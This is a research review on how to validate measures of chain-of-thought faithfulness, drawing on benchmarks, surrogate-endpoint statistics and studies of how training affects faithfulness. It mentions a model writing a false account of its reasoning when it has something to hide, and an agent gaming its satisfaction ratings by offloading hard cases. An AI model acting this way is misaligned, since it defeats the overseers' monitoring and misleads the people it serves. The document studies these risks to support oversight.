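In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues gave models numerical reasons for their choices. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options, such as ceiling height. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices without showing them the weights.

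The researchers used the models' later choices to estimate how heavily the models weighed each feature. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, to report those weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The original models' answers to the same questions were almost unrelated to the estimated weights, so common sense can't explain the result. After the researchers trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

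This is good evidence that a model can describe something real about how it decides. But the models described how they would choose without making the choice, so the study doesn't show that a chain of thought written before an answer reflects how the model reached that answer.

### Labels from human readers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids artificial reasoning by labelling more than 1,000 ordinary traces, which four models produced while answering 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts read each question, trace and answer, and looked for steps made up to justify an answer already chosen and steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. They labelled the traces separately, then discussed the difficult ones and discarded any they couldn't agree on. Their final agreement was high, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.97,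 but agreement after discussion is weak evidence of how consistently two new annotators working separately would label the same traces.

Under the annotators' instructions, a trace with errors could still be faithful. But the annotators could see only the text, and the sign of unfaithfulness they recorded most often was a skipped step. A skipped step makes an argument harder to follow, but it doesn't show that the model took the step and hid it, or that the model used another method.

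In one published example, a model is asked what "coma" originally stood for. It reasons in its trace that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, concludes that it never stood for a phrase, and chooses the matching option. The annotators marked the trace as unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, though it is hard to see what it overturned. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) objects more generally that human evaluation assumes people can tell from a trace what went on inside the model.

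Shen and colleagues tested eleven ways of detecting the traces labelled unfaithful, and language models acting as judges usually did best. On Llama-3.1-8B's logic traces, the best judge had an F1 of 77.7, compared with 47.9 for inserting mistakes and 35.4 for guessing. F1 combines how many of the unfaithful traces a method finds with how often the traces it flags are unfaithful. The judges read the same text as the annotators, so their lead over the editing tests may come partly from making the same mistakes as the annotators.

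*C2-Faith* (2026) gets more certain labels by inserting a logical break into a sound solution or deleting some of its steps. But those labels indicate whether the text supports the answer, not whether the model used the text.

### Right answers and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the human labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* and found that they depend heavily on whether the model got the answer right.

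| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

The annotators labelled 45% of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers. A rule that ignored the reasoning and labelled every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful would correctly identify 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69%) and 682 of the 963 faithful ones (71%). For a yes-or-no rule like this, the AUC is the average of those two rates, or 0.70. None of the measures that edit or analyse the steps did better. Only GPT-4o-mini, which judged each trace without seeing the correct answer, had a higher AUC, at 0.78.

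The concentration of unfaithful traces on wrong answers may be uncertain, because the counts in the original paper put the share at 52% instead of 69%.

Looking at right and wrong answers separately prevents a measure from scoring well just by detecting mistakes. The judge's AUC was 0.83 among traces with right answers and 0.68 among those with wrong answers, where no other measure was detectably better than chance. The weak results on wrong answers matter because someone trying to find out why a model went wrong needs to know whether its trace records the actual error.

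A measure that removes one step at a time and records how much the answer's probability changes scored below chance. Its AUC was 0.35 overall and 0.33 among right answers, so it tended to rate traces that people had labelled unfaithful as more faithful than the others. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a made-up justification no longer supports the answer. Question difficulty could also produce this pattern, because on a hard question a model may both depend more on its text and write an argument with more gaps for annotators to notice.

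We can conclude that the step-removal measure is backwards only if the labels are right. The measure tests whether the answer depends on the steps, while the annotators judged whether the steps explained it convincingly. If a model needs a clumsy argument to reach its answer, the measure will rate the trace as faithful, but a reader may not.

### Do constructed cases resemble ordinary ones?

A test can do well on the cases used to develop it and much worse elsewhere, which epidemiologists call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which a study compares patients known to have bacterial infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and a new test correctly classifies 97% of each group. In the general population, the test correctly classifies only 72% of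 infected people and 92% of uninfected people. If 10% of a doctor's patients are infected, a positive result would be correct 78% of the time at the accuracy found in the study, but 50% of the time at the accuracy found in the general population.

Researchers choose constructed traces, like the patients in the first study, because their status is clear. A measure should therefore look more accurate on them than on ordinary traces, so poor results on constructed traces are evidence against using it on ordinary ones. But this holds only if the constructed traces are unfaithful in the same way as ordinary ones.

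Angdembay and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained one set on traces from models that had been given the right answer and told to write a derivation for it. These probes distinguished such derivations from genuine solutions in all seven models tested, but did not reliably identify the traces that people had labelled unfaithful. Other probes were trained on cases where a hint had changed a wrong answer to a right one and the trace did not mention the hint. These did slightly better. For Llama-3.1-8B, they reached an average AUC of 0.62 on the human-labelled traces with wrong answers. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they worked only when the hinted questions were about logic rather than mathematics.

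So the cases that were easiest to produce and detect had the least in common with the human labels. The hint cases have the same weakness as other tests that hint at the right answer, because the models got 59% of the questions in these cases right when the researchers asked once more without the hint.

### Predicting what the model will do next

When no reference standard is good enough, Pavlou and colleagues suggest checking a test against later clinical events. The nearest equivalent for a model's explanation is to check whether it helps an observer predict what the model does next.

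*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations help predict their other answers. It covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about real records, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answers to 7,000 related questions, once without the explanation and once with it. Most of these questions were about a record that differed from the original in one or two details. The researchers scored the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, using the same formula as Lewis-Lim and colleagues.

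Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The average share ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. The main results concern explanations written for users, but the researchers reached the same conclusion with chains of thought. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, with both people and models making the predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

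For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

An explanation might help an observer just by being sensible, without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were consistently but only slightly more helpful. For the GPT-5 family, they produced 35.9% of the possible improvement, compared with 31.7% for the replacements.

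The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and it probably is. But in every family, borrowed explanations were at least 88% as useful as the originals. Some borrowed explanations may have been accurate by coincidence, since two models that give the same answer often have similar reasons. Even so, most of the explanations' predictive value doesn't depend on access to the computation being explained.

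*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests a more specific claim by asking a model to edit a text so that the model would classify it differently. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-point rise in how often the edit changed the classification. Mayne and colleagues found no such steady trend. Their smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not reliably better.

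### How explanations can help while the measures fail

The discouraging results are mostly about the measures, while the study of 18 models is about the explanations themselves. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 explanations are accurate and a measure ranks them at random. Its AUC is 0.5, so it doesn't help find the 200 inaccurate ones, but a reader who believed all 1,000 would be right 80% of the time.

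The two kinds of study also have different endpoints. In a summary of their work, Mayne and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, whether an explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning, from causal faithfulness, whether the explanation helped produce the answer. If someone decides instantly and then gives the true reason, their explanation has explanatory faithfulness but not causal faithfulness. Measures that edit the trace test causal faithfulness, so they will tend to give low scores to accurate explanations that the model didn't need.

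Mayne and colleagues argue that explanatory faithfulness matters more in the long run, because more capable models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That is a fair prediction, but the change would also remove a safeguard, because a model that doesn't need its written steps can write a false account and still reach the answer. The questions about patients and employees gave the models no obvious reason to write false accounts, and Mayne and colleagues say nobody yet knows how faithfulness in such harmless settings relates to faithfulness when a model has something to hide.

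## Whether a change in the measure predicts a change in faithfulness

A developer choosing between two prompts needs to know whether the one that scores higher on a trace measure will also produce more faithful traces. Testing this requires many interventions whose effects on both the measure and faithfulness are known, and nobody seems to have published such a set. The most developed method for this test comes from work on AI products. The closest evidence is from experiments that compare models before and after training.

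### Ship, test or discard

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, gives the example of a company changing its customer-support agent. Before releasing the change, the company can have a language model judge a sample of replies, which is quick. Or it can give some customers the new version and count how many problems stay resolved for a week without a human stepping in. This live test takes longer but measures the outcome the company wants.

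The company can use its past changes, for which it has both results, to estimate the chance that a new change will improve the outcome. It ships the change without a live test if that chance is at least 90%, discards it if the chance is at most 10%, and runs a live test otherwise.

In the example, the judge's score is a fairly good surrogate, with a trial-level *R*² of 0.6. The company can ship changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points (14% of changes) and discard those that lower it by at least 3.02 (6%). The other 80% still need a live test. If *R*² were 0.9, the shipping threshold would fall to 1.85 points.

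The outcome must also be defined carefully. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) mentions an agent that passes hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff and keeps the easy cases. Such an agent could get better satisfaction ratings without giving better support.

### Noise hides a good measure

The company never sees the true effect of a past change, only estimates of its effects on the score and on the outcome. Random error in either estimate makes the two look less closely related than they are. For each one, define reliability as

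variance of the true effects / (variance of the true effects + variance of the noise).

In Schultzberg's example, the reliability of the score effects is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and that of the outcome effects is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. The *R*² that the company would calculate from its records is therefore about

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A company that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful measure. But it knows roughly how noisy each estimate is, so it can subtract the noise variance from the observed variances and recover a figure close to 0.6.

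The correction assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. If the company scores the same conversations it uses to measure the outcome, an unusual batch of customers can push both estimates in the same direction. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the corrected *R*² from about 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. Incomplete records can also inflate the corrected *R*². If the company ran live tests only on changes that had passed an earlier screen, the correction can subtract more noise than the remaining data contain, and a true *R*² of 0.6 can come out as 1.

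### A judge that treats two versions differently

Larger samples reduce noise, but they don't help if the judge is biased towards one version. Suppose a change raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly approves 5% of bad replies from either version. It recognises 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The shares it approves are

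old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%.

A real improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25 points, and scoring more replies makes this estimate more precise without correcting it. If the judge had kept its old error rates on the new version, the measured gain would have been 1.7 points, too small but in the right direction. People have to label replies from both versions to find this kind of bias.

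The problem also applies to reasoning traces, though Schultzberg doesn't discuss them. Two methods of judging how often models admit to using hints ranked a Qwen model and an OLMo model in opposite orders, so at least one method must have treated the two models differently.

### What happened with 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments in which a website showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. The analysis used 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

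Both measurements were reliable (0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks), but the corrected *R*² was only 0.023. A rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale to justify shipping the headline without a live test, so the rule required a live test for all 183 changes.

These ratings were unlikely to predict clicks, since the judge rewarded headlines that gave away the point of the article and people often click because a headline withholds it. The example shows that the rule can screen out a useless measure, but the evidence that it works for a useful one comes from simulations.

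### Changes that skip the live test

Once a company starts using the rule, it runs live tests only on changes with middling scores. If large gains in the score stop bringing better outcomes, the company won't find out, because it ships those changes without measuring their outcomes.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, score gains beyond 2 points were associated with worse outcomes. The company kept shipping about 19 changes per period on the score alone, and 31% of them failed to help, compared with the promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the remaining live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

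The remedy is to test some of the changes that the rule would ship anyway. These must be chosen at random so that they represent the rest. When the simulated company audited 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began. The audits don't have to delay a release, because the live test can run during the release while a small share of customers keep the old version. Auditing fewer changes would still work, but detecting the problem would take longer.

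### Checking each new system with a few trusted labels

Schultzberg's rule depends on the next change resembling past ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* relies less on that assumption because it spends some money on checking every new system. Researchers take a sample of answers from one system, get trusted labels for them, and work out what label each judge's score corresponds to on average. This calibration turns the judge's scores for a new system into predicted labels. The researchers then get trusted labels for a small sample of the new system's answers and use

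average trusted label = average predicted label + average prediction error.

If the average error in the sample is clearly different from zero, the calibration doesn't hold for the new system. The researchers must then recalibrate or report no value for that system.

This check would have revealed the calibration error under the arithmetic prompt. A calibration based on traces written without the prompt predicts that 78% of traces written with it will be faithful, but only 58% are. Labelling 100 of the new traces would estimate the true figure to within about 10 points, which is close enough to detect a 20-point error.

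*Causal Judge Evaluation* tests the method on 4,961 user requests and five language-model systems. With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer. The 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. The calibration overrated the one deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on average, and the check flagged that system.

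The trusted labels came from GPT-5, however, so the test shows that a cheaper model's scores can predict GPT-5's labels. That may be good enough for judging whether a reply is helpful. Judging faithfulness requires knowing how the model reached its answer, and a stronger model still can't determine that from the same trace. A deliberately unhelpful system is also easier to detect than one that has changed slightly, and an average error of zero can hide large errors that cancel out.

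### Faithfulness at different stages of training

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, provide some of the best data on how an intervention changes faithfulness. They place a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model counts as faithful on that question if it meets three conditions:

- Without the flawed argument, its reasoning and answer agree.
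- With the flawed argument, they still agree, or the model explains why it changed its mind.
- The flawed argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

The study tested 12 models on 7,186 problems, including mathematics, law and code, and found that about half of the outputs were unfaithful. It also compared versions of two smaller models at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning here mainly rewards correct answers. The table shows the percentage of faithful results.

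| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered faithfulness by 14 points in one model and 10 in the other. But reinforcement learning on the MiMo base model made almost no difference, so the effect seems to depend on the model's earlier training.

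A model that got better at catching mistakes could also score worse on this test. If it openly points out the flaw in the argument and returns to its original answer, it fails, because the argument has changed neither its conclusion nor its answer. This is unlikely to explain all the failures, because in most failures among the 12 models, the model changed direction without explaining why.

This comparison gives effects on faithfulness but no matching effects on a trace measure. For individual outputs, Han and colleagues do test one trace measure, a reward from a public training project that scores how a model sets out its reasoning steps. The reward averaged 0.63 for coherent outputs and 0.67 for incoherent ones, and the direction of the difference varied between models. They also found almost no correlation (0.09) between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between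 models and tasks. This correlation doesn't answer the developer's question, because it compares scores across models and tasks instead of changes produced by an intervention.

### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) come closer to a trial-level analysis in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of problem, and measured two properties of its traces before and after training. Causal importance is how much the model's confidence in its answer changes, on average, when they cut the trace short at different points. Sufficiency is how often a second model, given the trace with its stated answer removed, reaches the same answer without the question as with it.

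Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Across tasks, the gain in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the change in causal importance, which could easily be chance, and 0.57 with the change in sufficiency. A developer who saw accuracy rise could therefore expect traces that were somewhat easier to follow, but not traces that the model relied on more.

Accuracy isn't a measure of the trace, and both outcomes are imperfect measures of faithfulness. The correlations could also be too low because Yu and colleagues didn't correct for noise. The 40 data points come from one kind of intervention, just as the ovarian cancer trials compared the same two treatments in 50 places.

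Yu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning can increase causal importance. They chose eight tasks on which both properties had ended close to zero, and first fine-tuned the model on 64 traces from a stronger model. Causal importance then reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without the fine-tuning.

In RFEval, by contrast, faithfulness fell when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. The two studies define faithfulness differently, and tasks chosen for scores near zero left little room for a further fall. Other results are also mixed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small Llama model on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning made it more faithful. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement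 learning generally made models that reason about images less faithful. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that gains in monitorability depended strongly on the training data. Reinforcement learning is probably too broad a category for a single prediction about faithfulness.

### Training for one measure and scoring the others

If several measures all tracked faithfulness, training a model to do well on one should improve its scores on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The study is also a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026).

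The researchers had a model write several traces for each question and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either on the highest-scoring trace or to prefer that trace to the lowest-scoring one. Afterwards they scored the model's new traces with the other measures. They did this for three models on science and logic questions.

Four of the measures were edits that Lanham and colleagues introduced: cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing the trace, and replacing it with filler. Training for one of these improved another in 96 of 144 combinations of measures, models, training methods and question sets, compared with about 72 expected if the measures had nothing in common. The measures seem to share something, but a developer who relied on one would often be wrong about whether another had improved.

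Training Llama-3.1-8B on science questions to be more sensitive to inserted mistakes raised its score on that measure from 0.10 to 0.19. Its score for cutting the trace short stayed at 0.12, and its paraphrasing score, which should be zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04. Across all the models, training for inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a good paraphrasing score requires the answer to stay the same after an edit, while scores on the other three measures improve when the answer changes. A model that became more sensitive to any edit could therefore improve on those three without becoming more faithful.

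Another measure makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checks whether its answer changes. In 47 of 55 cases, training for this measure improved scores on the four editing measures and on CC-SHAP, which compares influences on the answer with influences on the trace. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend the unlearning measure as the more reliable target. But the thesis cites a 2026 finding by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the score substantially. The measure may therefore partly reflect how easily unlearning disrupts the model.

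Sun and colleagues say that they measured agreement between imperfect measures and did not validate any of them. They read the traces whose scores had improved most and found that gains shared by several editing measures came mainly from reasoning that better supported the chosen answer. In one example, a model correctly chose a spa trip as good for health while its reasoning argued against it. After training, the reasoning supported the choice, which made the trace more coherent, but the model could have made the choice in the same way both times.

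### Why validity belongs to a class of interventions

Suppose a developer has measured the effects of six interventions exactly, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Change in trace measure | Change in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | +2 | +1 |
| Prompt B | +4 | +3 |
| Prompt C | +6 | +2 |
| Prompt D | +8 | +5 |
| Training run E | +10 | −4 |
| Training run F | +12 | −6 |

For the four prompts, the best-fitting line passes through zero, and each extra point on the measure is associated with 0.55 extra points of faithfulness (*R*² = 0.69). For the training runs, this line predicts that faithfulness would rise by 5.5 and 6.6 points, but it fell by 4 and 6.

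Adding the training runs to the data changes the slope to −0.76 and *R*² to 0.44. The new line is no better as a general rule, because it predicts that a prompt that gains 8 points on the measure, as Prompt D did, will lower faithfulness by 0.6 points, but Prompt D raised it by 5. Reporting only *R*² would also hide the reversal, because squaring a correlation removes its sign.

How much faithfulness changes with the measure depends on how an intervention raises the measure. A prompt might raise it by getting the model to write down work it would otherwise have done silently, while training might teach the model a style of writing that scores well on it. A measure can therefore be called valid only for specified interventions. Similarly, in cancer research, the relationship between a surrogate and the outcome can vary substantially between groups of patients whose tumours differ at the molecular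 level, according to Li and Wei.

Pooling different classes of intervention can also make a useless measure look good. Schultzberg constructs two classes in which the measure doesn't predict the outcome, so *R*² is zero within each. But one class tends to raise both the measure and the outcome, and the other tends to lower both, so pooling them gives an *R*² of 0.81. A company could use the measure only to infer which class a change belonged to, which it would already know.

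Researchers therefore have to define the class of interventions before they see the results. Otherwise, they could exclude the two training runs as a special case and report an R² of 0.69. A narrow class makes a shared slope more plausible but leaves fewer interventions to estimate it from. Four data points are far too few even within the class of prompts, where the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.57 to 1.67.

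### How training on a measure differs from treating a patient

Training on a trace measure adjusts the model in response to its scores, whereas a cholesterol drug doesn't change in response to a patient's blood tests. The training process repeatedly has the model write traces, scores them with the measure, and changes the model to make high-scoring traces more likely. If the measure mistakenly gives high scores to a certain phrase or layout, training will reinforce that phrase or layout just as it reinforces real improvements.

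Choosing the best of many existing prompts is less risky than training. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 50 prompts from a well-studied class, they can use the past relationship between the measure and faithfulness to predict what a prompt with that score will do. Training can produce kinds of trace that none of the past interventions produced, and the old data can't show what a high score means for those.

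Training also changes the system that writes the traces, whereas a medical trial follows the same patients and can measure their cholesterol in the same way before and after treatment. A judge that was accurate on the old model's writing may be less accurate on the new model's. This is the same bias that turned an improvement into a decline in Schultzberg's example.

Because of these differences, training on a measure should be a class of its own, and evidence from prompts shouldn't count towards it. The differences don't mean that training always makes traces worse. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that some kinds of training weaken the link between a model's trace and its behaviour, and that a different training objective can restore most or all of that link.

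### The study that is missing

A proper trial-level study of a trace measure is feasible, at least for prompts. It could take the form below, which adapts Schultzberg's method to faithfulness.

The researchers would first write down the class of changes, for example changes to the instructions given to one family of open models. They would also fix the trace measure and the version of any judge that calculates it. They could combine several measures, such as length and verifier score, into an index. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) extends the medical trial-level method to such indices. It also states assumptions of the method that no data can test, so the researchers would have to argue for theirs.

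Researchers would measure faithfulness on tasks like those in BonaFide, where the answer shows which computation the model performed. They would randomly assign half the questions to the trace measure and half to the faithfulness test, so that an unusual set of questions couldn't affect both estimates. Each new prompt would also need its own fresh run of the original prompt, because a fluke in a shared run would shift every estimated effect.

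The researchers need many traces to measure each prompt's effect accurately. If about 60% of traces are faithful and they test 1,000 with each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. The true effects of Prompts A to D have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, so noise would account for most of the variation in the measured effects. With 10,000 traces per prompt, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. People couldn't label that many traces, but a program could generate questions about price lists and, for most of the traces, check which prices appear.

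The study would also need many prompts. Schultzberg simulated a rule meant to approve unhelpful changes at most 5% of the time. The rule exceeded that limit in 20% of simulations when it was based on 100 past changes, and in 6% when it was based on 400. A study of 200 prompts with 10,000 faithfulness tests in each arm would need four million traces, which is a lot but not unreasonable for short questions and a small model.

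After subtracting the noise, the researchers would estimate the slope, the *R*² and the threshold at which a gain on the measure justifies a claim about faithfulness. They would then predict the effects of prompts they had set aside at the start. If the relationship holds, a plot of actual against predicted effects should follow a line through the origin with a slope of 1.

They should also set aside a different class of intervention, such as fine-tuning runs, and make predictions for that too. In the invented example, this test would expose the problem, because predictions based on the prompts show gains of 5.5 and 6.6 points, while the training runs produce losses. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the measure also works for fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning would need its own test.

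Training runs are the harder case because few organisations could afford hundreds of them for one study. Researchers could train very small models instead, but would have to assume that larger ones behave similarly. For a major new model, it would be more realistic to follow *Causal Judge Evaluation* and directly measure the faithfulness of a modest sample of its traces. With only two versions to compare, a few thousand traces from each would be enough to detect a fall in faithfulness as large as those in RFEval.

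If the measure passes, developers who rely on it would still need random audits, just as drugs given accelerated approval need confirmatory trials. They would run the full faithfulness test on a random share of the prompts they adopt on the measure alone, and compare the result with the prediction. The audits should also include some ordinary questions, tested by whatever slower methods are available, because a prompt might make a model more faithful about which price list it used but not when it explains a medical recommendation.
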